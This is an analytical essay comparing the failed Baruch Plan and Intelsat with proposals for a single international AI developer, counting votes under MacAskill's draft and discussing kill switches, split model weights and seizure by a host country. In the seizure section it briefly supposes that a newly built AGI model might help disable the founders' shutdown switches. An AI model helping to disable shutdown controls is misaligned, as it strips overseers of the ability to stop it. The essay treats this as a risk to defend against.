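In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and three industrial executives. In about seven weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

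The consultants unanimously concluded that a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors would not work. Power stations and bombs need the same mines and many of the same plants, so an inspector would have to find out what the owner intended to do with the product. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able physicists would want such a job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they inspected, and might not recognise a new kind of plant. Each country would also suspect others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

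The consultants instead proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, own everything dangerous. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and plants that produced material for bombs, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors, and could run power stations under licence with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it unsuitable for bombs. About half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants.

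Ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. An inspector who finds a uranium mine learns very little if countries may mine for peaceful purposes, but if only the Authority may mine, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority's engineers would also learn much of what an inspector needs to know through their ordinary work. MAGIC's upper compute threshold would similarly make any very large training run outside the laboratory illegal, regardless of its purpose.

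The plan depended on two technical claims. The consultants were right that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, but they were wrong about denaturing, which Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe as technically impossible. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, criticised the idea soon after the report came out. The boundary between safe and dangerous activities was therefore partly in the wrong place from the start. The consultants expected the boundary to move and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it, but they left open which changes would need the consent of governments. Anyone who sets a compute threshold has to answer the same question.

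### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and revised the plan before presenting it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

Baruch's main addition was punishment for violators. The consultants had wanted a system that gave other countries enough warning to respond, alone or together. In his speech, available as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" under penalties fixed in the treaty. The penalties would apply to anyone who illegally held a bomb or the material for one, seized or obstructed the Authority's plants, or ran a dangerous project without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council would be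 able to use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which would leave little time for debate.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help them. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto in atomic matters was essential, and Zaidi and Dafoe think this left him little room to compromise.

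The order of steps was a more serious problem. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the control system was working. Long before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium deposits, and that the United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue with the plan.

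Zaidi and Dafoe present the early survey as part of Baruch's version, but much of the imbalance was already in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. That report also made raw materials the Authority's first job and left the date when America would stop making bombs to be decided later. Some imbalance is hard to avoid when one country is ahead, because it has to give up its lead in stages and will want to see that the others are complying before it goes further.

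The lead was also easier to share in 1946 than it would be in AI. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme, and accepted that risk. At METR's current doubling time, a year of AI progress lets models complete tasks about ten times as long.

### The Soviet reply and the end of the talks

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that Gromyko added in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary, but said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Only the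 United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed within months in return for promises nobody could check.

The Soviet government also had good reasons to distrust the American plan. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and the physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice. Foreign inspectors would also learn where Soviet plants were, which would help anyone who wanted to bomb them. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot did call for an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

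On 30 December 1946 the commission endorsed the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No plan could work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention amounted to a veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and that the negotiators gave up in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

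#### How sincere the support was

Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the Acheson–Lilienthal report was a sincere proposal. Many of the officials who adopted the plan were less committed. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was continuing the talks for propaganda. Baruch preferred no deal to one with real concessions, because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

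Overconfidence made it easier to let the talks fail. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. In December 1945 he claimed that a trust run by the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. The Soviet Union found enough uranium anyway and tested its bomb less than four years later. This is a reason to doubt that control of advanced chips would hold back a determined state indefinitely, even though chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find.

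Stalin was no more committed to a deal. By August 1945 he had decided to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable.

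Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks would probably have failed even with better diplomacy, because there were more than enough other reasons for failure. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. Zaidi and Dafoe are nonetheless impressed that such a radical proposal became official American policy. The war had discredited ordinary politics, and Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. Governments have not yet seen an equally clear demonstration of what AI can do.

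*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, takes the Baruch Plan's failure as a sign of how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that one powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Later history supports this, since governments eventually agreed on weaker measures, including the IAEA in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

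But one failure in the first year of the Cold War is weak evidence that countries could never agree to such a monopoly. The plan required the United States to give up a weapon that only it had, and the Soviet Union to stop trying to catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe list rough military parity as one of the few circumstances in which a deal might have been possible, because each side could then have made similar concessions. In AI, the best Chinese developers are only a few months behind the American ones, so an agreement today would be less one-sided, unless an intelligence explosion made that lead decisive.

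### Would the Authority have been a world government?

If every state had joined, the Atomic Development Authority would have had authority over all states, the first mark of a de facto world government. It would have governed only atomic energy, but its powers would have been extensive. It would have owned mines and factories on its members' territory, and the consultants suggested that an international court might ask a country to admit the Authority's inspectors to a suspicious site. Baruch's version would also have bound the great powers, because it removed the veto.

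The consultants deliberately did not give the Authority the second mark, the ability to defeat any challenge. They accepted that it could not defend a plant against the country where the plant stood, and that any United Nations guard would be little more than symbolic. Their safeguard against capture of the Authority was to spread plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, in effect starting an arms race on fairly equal terms.

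However, the report did not say what would happen to America's existing bombs. Some people wanted to destroy them, and others wanted to give them to the United Nations to use against aggressors. An authority with the world's only atomic bombs and no veto to restrain it would have come much closer to having the second mark.

The Baruch Plan's proposed authority would have had some power beyond weapons, because it would have decided where to build large power plants and who received their electricity. But it could not have taxed anyone, redrawn a border or commanded an army. Without the bombs, it would have been an exceptionally powerful agency rather than a world government.

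Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, and spoke of "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". A lead in nuclear weapons loses much of its value once rivals can retaliate, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious limit of this kind on the value of a lead in AI. A clause making an AI developer the world's leader in its field could therefore give it far more power than the same clause would have given the Atomic Development Authority.

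The founders of an AI project could copy the idea of a strategic balance by distributing data centres and model weights among the members. This would make the members safer from the project and from one another, because each would still have the latest model if the project collapsed or somebody captured it. But every copy would be another opportunity for theft. Baruch expected that a country that seized a plant would need up to a year to make a bomb, whereas a government that seized the weights and a data centre could start using the model almost immediately.

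### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was the only Western country that could launch large communications satellites, but it could not run an international telephone network alone, because a satellite call to France, for example, required a ground station in France and a French telephone service willing to use it. The American government therefore had a reason to offer other countries part ownership of the system. COMSAT, a private company created under a 1962 American law, would represent the United States.

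Intelsat's members signed interim agreements in August 1964. The UK Treaty Series printed them as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). An annex gave each member a quota, which determined its share of the costs. Each member's votes equalled its quota, according to the copy in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library.

COMSAT began with 61% of the votes. New members would reduce everyone's share, but their quotas could total no more than 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. Important decisions required COMSAT's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. COMSAT could block any of these decisions but could not pass one alone, and the Western European members, with about 30% between them, could stop it if they voted together. COMSAT also managed the system and awarded the contracts, so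 the United States had physical control as well as most of the votes.

Other countries accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The agreement provided for a later conference on permanent arrangements, and in the meantime members gained a service they could not have built themselves. By the end of 1968 the first satellite, Early Bird, had worked for 42 months without a failure, according to COMSAT (1969). That December a newer satellite carried 82 telephone circuits after a transatlantic cable broke. Membership reached 67 by February 1969, and the system achieved full global coverage that year, according to COMSAT's ten-year history.

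#### How the American share fell

The conference on permanent arrangements opened in Washington on 24 February 1969 and took about two and a half years. It produced the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), which came into force on 12 February 1973. The agreement tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and capped any one member's votes on the governing board at 40%. A major decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. So even with 40%, the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking a major decision. A separate assembly gave each government one vote. Intelsat's own staff gradually took over management from COMSAT.

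As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to roughly a quarter in the early 1980s and a fifth by the late 1990s. Poorer members gained votes, and they also benefited from Intelsat's uniform pricing. A country with little traffic paid the same rate for the same service as one on a busy transatlantic route. Members also earned a return on their investment.

#### A monopoly with large exceptions

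Intelsat never had a complete legal monopoly. Members that wanted to use a separate international system had to consult Intelsat first and avoid causing it significant economic harm. But they could build domestic systems, and the agreement exempted satellites used only for national security. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

US control of rocket launches protected Intelsat's position at least as well as the treaty did. The United States launched the Symphonie satellite in 1974 only after its owners, France and West Germany, agreed not to use it commercially. This strengthened the European case for an independent rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A supplier that uses its control of a scarce input to protect a monopoly gives its customers a reason to develop their own supply, and buyers of advanced chips could start making their own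 if chip supply were used this way.

The United States turned against the arrangement it had founded. In 1984 President Reagan declared that competing international systems were in the national interest, and the private company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. Fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company and kept a small intergovernmental organisation to supervise its public-service commitments.

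Intelsat had none of the three marks. States could refuse to join, and the Soviet Union did. The organisation had no army or other means of resisting a powerful member, and it had authority only over its own satellites and, to a limited extent, competing ones.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

| | Atomic energy in 1946 | Satellites in 1964 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium | Rockets, mostly American in the West | Advanced chips from a few companies |
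| Ease of monitoring | Mines and plants are hard to hide | Satellites are visible in orbit | Chips can be counted, but algorithms and copied weights are easy to hide |
| Military value | Very high | Useful, but armed forces had their own satellites | Potentially very high |
| Speeds up its own development | No | No | Increasingly |
| Main developers | Governments | Companies and national space agencies | Companies |

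AI resembles both technologies in having few suppliers of an essential input. It is closer to atomic energy in its military value and in the difficulty of separating civilian from military work. The same model might find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair, or in an enemy's software for an army to exploit. Intelsat's members avoided this problem by leaving military satellites out of the agreement. A treaty creating a sole AI developer could not exempt military work, because a state with the right to train frontier models for its armed forces would keep most of what the treaty was supposed to take away.

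Inspectors would find AI harder to track than uranium. Weapons-grade material is used up or stays in one place, and a country that gives it away no longer has it. Model weights can be copied in minutes, and the owner may not notice. AI is also already part of the economy, whereas atomic power was only a prospect in 1946. A monopoly over frontier AI would take a profitable business away from companies that would lobby against it, and the planners of 1946 hardly had to consider such opposition.

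Neither case can settle whether a sole developer would turn into a world government. The Atomic Development Authority was never created, so nobody knows whether its members could have kept it within its charter, or whether spreading its plants among them would have prevented a seizure. Intelsat stayed within its limits for decades, but it never had a technology that would have let it escape them. Its record is good evidence that governments can jointly run a profitable technical enterprise, and that a dominant founder will sometimes accept a smaller share of the votes. But we can infer little from it about whether a founder would do so if the votes determined who controlled the world's most powerful military technology.

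Intelsat's members could also safely accept unequal terms in 1964 and improve them later, because American satellites did not become a means of dominating them in the meantime. The conference on permanent arrangements alone took about thirty months. At the doubling time METR currently estimates, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about eight times during a negotiation that long. If states joined a sole developer on provisional terms, the member in physical control might no longer need their consent by the time they agreed on better ones.

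## Who would control it, and whether one member would dominate

William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought, January 2026) is an unusually detailed plan for dividing control of an international AI developer. MacAskill includes a draft treaty in plain English and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but he gives numbers, so readers can work out who would win a vote.

### What the draft proposes

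The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to making advanced chips. Any member that wanted to train its own model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimated computation used to train Grok 4, would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

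Founders would receive equity in proportion to the money they invest. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacking members. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote.

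Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These major decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting constraints on the model specification, deploying a model, releasing its weights, excluding a would-be member and amending the treaty.

MacAskill gives the United States a majority because it already dominates AI and the most likely alternative is an American project that other countries have no control over. Forethought, in its introduction to the series, describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

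The list of major decisions leaves out appointing the project's director and starting or pausing training runs. It also leaves out using a finished model inside the project to do AI research, unless that counts as deployment. A "responsible scaling policy", a set of precautions that a developer must take as its models become more capable, would need two-thirds of the votes, and a strict one could cover some of these gaps. Without a strict policy, the United States could start an intelligence explosion through an ordinary vote that it would win alone.

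### Counting the votes

The figures below are calculated from MacAskill's published percentages, assuming that nobody abstains and that "two-thirds" means two-thirds of the voting shares.

On an ordinary decision, the United States would have 52 votes against at most 48, so it would always win. It could also block any major decision, because the others could not reach two-thirds without it. To pass a major decision if all 100 shares carried votes, it would need nearly 15 more votes, which is almost exactly what the other eight founders hold together. If one founder with an average share refused, the United States would need a vote or two from outside the founding group.

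The 23% for sale could change this, because shares bought by companies or individuals carry no vote. If companies and individuals bought all 23 shares, only 77 shares would vote, and the 52 American shares would be 67.5% of them, enough to pass a major decision. If governments bought one of the 23, the United States would still reach exactly two-thirds. The United States would also have 52 of 77 votes before any of the 23 were sold, when the project would be choosing its contractor and writing its first model specification.

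MacAskill does not make clear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes. His board of governors would include only countries with more than 1% of the investment, and even India's part of the 10% would be only about 0.9% of the equity if every country qualified. If the 10% carried no votes, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes as long as at least 12 of the 23 shares for sale were unsold or belonged to buyers without votes.

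| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | United States | Other founders | Could the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 52.0% | 15.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 16.7% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 19.5% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | 22.4% | Yes |

If the United States could reach two-thirds alone, the only remaining check would be the rule that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree. Any four founders could then block a decision. The United States would need five partners, and four of them could come from the Five Eyes.

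However, this rule appears only in the proposal's main text. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders. If governments signed this draft, the United States could begin by choosing the contractor, loosening the constraints on the model specification and amending the treaty, all without any ally's support.

This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill wants meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions. Adding the founders' rule to the treaty would easily correct it. The treaty could instead require 67 of all 100 shares for major decisions, whether or not the shares carried votes, but such decisions would then be hard to pass if few governments bought shares.

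### Other voting systems

The United States can veto major decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), it has only 16.49% of the votes, but major decisions need 85%. Most day-to-day decisions need only 50%, so to win one the United States needs allies with about twice as many votes as its own. It has let its share fall over the years to make room for new members, but has always kept enough votes for a veto.

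How often a member's vote would change the result can be a better measure of its power than its share of the votes. Research by Leech, cited in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), found that American power in the IMF is much greater than the American share of the votes, but declines steeply as the required majority rises. A high threshold protects a large member from decisions it dislikes, but makes it harder for that member to get the decisions it wants. By the same measure, the United States would have all the power over ordinary decisions in Intelsat for AGI, because no combination of other votes could change a result.

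ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is the closest existing comparison for a joint technical project that includes rivals. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by its own account a rough survey, lists the European Union as holding 45.6% of ITER's votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States as holding 9.1% each. The EU, the largest contributor, therefore cannot outvote all the other members combined, and many decisions, including the budget and the choice of director-general, need unanimity. But fusion research gives no member a chance to dominate the others, so governments could accept these terms at little risk.

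Each of the fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council has one vote, and a substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The great powers insisted on the veto when they founded the organisation in 1945. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts that the American senator Tom Connally told objectors they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, then tore up his own copy. The permanent members had cast 320 vetoes by 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of these, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Abolishing the veto would require all five to ratify the change, so any privilege that the founders of a sole developer grant at the start would probably be very hard to remove.

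If every new training run needs general consent, a single member's veto can stop the project. If the project may instead continue until members vote to halt it, a member that wants to continue can use its veto to keep the project going. For a dangerous technology, it would be safer to require broad agreement to proceed and let a minority stop the work. Under MacAskill's draft, approving a training run and halting the project would apparently both be ordinary decisions, which the United States would control.

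Giving each state one vote would formally remove American dominance. New Zealand's five million people would have as much say as 340 million Americans. The UN General Assembly works this way, and in February 2026 it appointed a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Losing that vote mattered little to the United States because the panel only writes reports. The United States would be much less likely to give its best chips to a laboratory governed by the same voting rule. Forethought mentions that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting there.

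| Body | How it divides votes | What important decisions need | What one member can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (draft) | By equity; United States 52% | Two-thirds of votes and, in the main text, two-thirds of founders | The United States can pass ordinary decisions and block major ones |
| IMF | By financial quota; United States 16.49% | 85% of votes | The United States can block major decisions |
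| ITER | By contribution; European Union 45.6% | Unanimity on many matters | Any member can block those matters |
| UN Security Council | One vote each | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | Any of five permanent members can block |
| UN General Assembly | One vote each | A two-thirds majority | Nothing |

Even if members had equal votes, one person could control a sole developer if its charter required that person's approval for every decision. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft charter for President Trump's Board of Peace, a new international organisation, gave each member state one vote but made every decision subject to the approval of the chairman, who would be Trump. JURIST's *A Veto You Can’t See* (2026) adds that the charter names Trump personally rather than the American president, and that every amendment needs his confirmation.

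#### Fixing the weights

MacAskill and Hadshar want each country's voting power to be fixed as well as weighted. They argue in their note on world government that AI could let a country's population grow rapidly, through either digital citizens or people raised by robots. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take over the project. They acknowledge that fixed weights might eventually become very disproportionate.

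Voting shares can lag behind economic weight even at an ordinary pace of change, as they have at the IMF and the World Bank. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its voting share in these institutions has not kept up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). This helped motivate China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. A country dissatisfied with its share of a sole developer could not lawfully found a competitor, so it would have to accept its share, bargain for more or break the treaty.

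### Which countries should belong

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a body that represents the whole world. They doubt that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and they fear that pressing for one might lead the US to build AGI alone. They also expect a coalition to resist dictatorship better than a single country would, because each government would fear the others and demand checks on them. If one became authoritarian, the rest could also oppose it.

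Forethought adds that a worldwide electorate might favour authoritarian rule, citing a 24-country survey in which 64% of respondents approved of being governed by the military or a strong leader. Even in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, 31% approved. However, the survey is weak evidence of how governments would behave on an AI project's board.

They also argue from the number of people a project represents. Going from one autocrat to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies that number by 100 million, while expanding the coalition to all eight billion people multiplies it by only another 80. They therefore expect most of the gain in moral diversity to come from the first step. This is a good argument against autocracy, but it makes excluding most of humanity look like a minor loss. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly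 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls this arrangement unjust to the other 91% but accepts it because he thinks it may be the only feasible way to give more than one country a say.

The main reason to include China is that the race with its developers would otherwise continue. MacAskill would encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this more likely, but he presumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. Under the draft, even if China bought the entire 23%, it would have little influence, with no power over ordinary decisions and a need for about ten more percentage points from other members to block a major one. The United States could also prevent China from buying so much, unless the treaty made share sales a major decision.

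Governments have had a similar debate over China's share of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank. A larger share could make the institutions more legitimate and bring in more Chinese money. Opponents point to China's conduct as a member. Congressional Research Service analysts mention reports that Chinese officials pressed World Bank staff to improve China's rating in a publication and pressed employees from Taiwan to obtain Chinese passports. Similar pressure inside an AI laboratory could lead to the theft of its models, but China would have less reason to steal them if it were already entitled to use them.

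A UN project would have the strongest claim to represent everyone. At the General Assembly's February meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI. MacAskill thinks a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but also less feasible, more generous to authoritarian governments and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. The American objection to a panel of forty scientists suggests he is right about feasibility.

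Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with the United States and its allies and leaving agreements with adversaries until the last phase. This order is probably the most realistic, but a rival that joined late would face a project with a larger lead and settled rules, and would have good reason to see the invitation as a demand to surrender. A coalition of democracies would be easier to form, but a body that included China from the start would have a much better chance of ending the race.

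### Who would hold the machines

A government that lost a vote could ignore the result if it had the computers, the model weights and the people who knew how to use them. MacAskill recognises this, and several of his proposals would make it physically difficult for the United States to take over the project. The draft treaty includes only one of these proposals, which is to divide the data centres.

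#### Data centres

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. This would be a more even split than in May 2025, when Epoch AI put the American share of AI computing power at about three-quarters. Five American companies owned 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

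An even split would therefore take time to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that data centre projects move faster in the United States than in most other countries, though limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly slow them. Starting quickly would mean using mostly American data centres and trusting that an even split would come later.

Even when complete, the split would not make the two sides equal. American companies would still own most of the computers outside the project, and the US government could requisition them. The other half of the project's chips might be spread over eight countries, which would have to coordinate in an emergency. The draft treaty would also allow a single founder to host all of that half, which would give that country far more influence than its votes alone would.

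#### Shutdown switches

MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country access to "kill switches" for the data centres, so that any other founder could shut the project down if the United States seized it after creating AGI. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he concedes that the United States might not accept this. He credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States might accept this version more readily, but the other founders would have little protection because they could not disable the American chips.

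Shared switches would also make accidental or malicious shutdowns more likely. If each of the nine governments had an independent 1% chance each year of using its switch by mistake or in bad faith, the chance of at least one shutdown would be about 9% a year. If a shutdown needed two governments, the chance would fall to about 0.3%, but two governments would then have to agree while a seizure was under way.

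A host government could also cut the cable to a switch. Controls inside the chips themselves would be harder to defeat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that would run only models approved by an international authority. For this to work well, nearly all the world's AI chips would need such controls. Shared switches and restricted chips are both still proposals. A witness before Canada's parliament described an AI "off-switch" as a technical, institutional and legal capability that governments had yet to build, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

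#### Split weights

If it is technically feasible, MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, an established method from 1979. The founders would probably use it to divide the encryption key rather than the weights, because the key is much smaller.

With nine founders and a threshold of six, the method works as follows. Somebody treats the key *s* as the constant term of a polynomial of degree five:

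*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

The other coefficients are random, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Each founder receives one point on the curve, such as *f*(1) or *f*(2). Any six points determine the polynomial, and therefore the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders who combined theirs would learn nothing about the key.

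The United States would have no special position in this scheme. Six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights without it, even though it could veto their release under the voting rules. If the United States left or seized its half of the data centres, the others could continue with the latest model, provided they had stored a copy. Washington might object to the scheme for this reason.

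Encryption's main weakness is that it protects a stored model much better than one in use. A data centre ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers dividing the computation so that a model could produce an answer only if several parties' machines took part. The other parties could then stop the model by withdrawing their machines. But the central data centre would have to be secure even against its host country. It would also receive mostly intermediate numbers rather than users' questions and the model's answers, which would make misuse harder to notice.

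#### Staff and the contracted company

The project would hire one or more companies to develop its AI. MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. The project would own the resulting models, but the contractor's engineers would know how to build the next one. They would also implement the board's constraints on the model specification in training, and most board members would have to rely on them to find out whether this had worked. The founders could reduce this dependence by hiring two companies to check each other and placing their own engineers in both.

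The nationality of senior staff can also matter. By custom, the president of the World Bank and the first deputy managing director of the IMF have always been Americans. Several studies cited by the Congressional Research Service suggest that American allies tend to get more favourable IMF programmes. The United States has acquired this influence with far less than a majority of the votes. In Intelsat for AGI it would have a majority, probably an American contractor and, unless the treaty provided otherwise, the power to appoint the director on its own.

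#### Seizure by the host country

A host government that wanted the project for itself could send in troops. It might also have a lawful way to take over a contractor. Scher and colleagues point out that the American government can take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. A treaty could declare the project's own premises inviolable, as agreements with host countries commonly do for international organisations, but this protection would depend on the host's police and soldiers respecting it.

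After a seizure, the United States would have half of the project's chips, most of the world's other AI computers and probably the contractor's staff. It might also have a usable copy of the weights, if its forces took the data centres while the model was running. The other founders would have the remaining chips, their parts of the key and any switches that still worked. A seizure would be most tempting just after the project had built AGI, when the model might be able to help disable those switches. The founders would therefore need to test the switches regularly against both human attackers and the project's latest models.

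#### Whether partners could withhold chips

The other founders' best protection may be that the United States cannot make enough advanced chips by itself. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. MacAskill suggests that chip-making countries could threaten to stop supplying the United States, or to supply China instead. These threats might not need to be very credible, because he asks the United States to give up so little.

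A complete cut-off would have a large effect within a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that received no new chips for a year would end it with less than a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. But its existing chips would keep working, so it would keep the AI capabilities it already had and progress more slowly.

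The founders could not impose such a cut-off on their own. According to Stanford HAI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. MacAskill's founding group does not include Taiwan. The Netherlands could refuse to sell TSMC new machines, but TSMC could keep producing with those it already had. The United States could also retaliate, since the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea all rely on its military protection.

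Advanced AI could weaken this leverage further. If AI researchers made rapid progress through better software alone, the United States might reach superintelligence with its existing chips, before a cut-off did much harm. AI might later help it develop its own supply chain, though building factories would still take time.

MacAskill now thinks it more likely than when he first wrote the proposal that a software-only intelligence explosion would be relatively muted. If he is right, chip-making countries would keep their leverage for longer, and the United States would have more reason to respect the treaty. Otherwise, those countries' threats would lose force at about the time they needed them most. They would be wise to insist on working switches, a founders' veto in the treaty and data centres on their own soil before the project trained its first model. MacAskill advises them to form a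 coalition before negotiating with Washington, because they could bargain for more together than separately.

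## How a development body could take on governing powers

The founders of a sole developer can agree on votes, shares and data centres and still misjudge what it will be doing ten years later. Mission creep could turn it into a government even if there is no intelligence explosion and nobody intends it, because each new task could seem like a sensible way to finish the last one.

Suppose the founding treaty gives a laboratory only one power, the exclusive right to train models above a compute threshold. Its powers might then grow in the steps below, though some could happen in a different order or at the same time.

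| Task | Power gained | Would the treaty have to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policing outside training | To permit or forbid other people's large training runs | No, this comes with the monopoly |
| Tracking chips | To inspect data centres and influence who may build them | Probably not, if the treaty provides for verification |
| Restricting research | To decide which methods people may study, use or publish | Yes, unless the founders included this power |
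| Controlling use | To decide who may use the best AI, and for what | No, an owner can set terms for its own systems |
| Distributing income | To reward or penalise governments | No, if the treaty leaves the formula to the board |
| Advising and defending governments | To influence decisions that have nothing to do with AI | No, governments would ask for the help |

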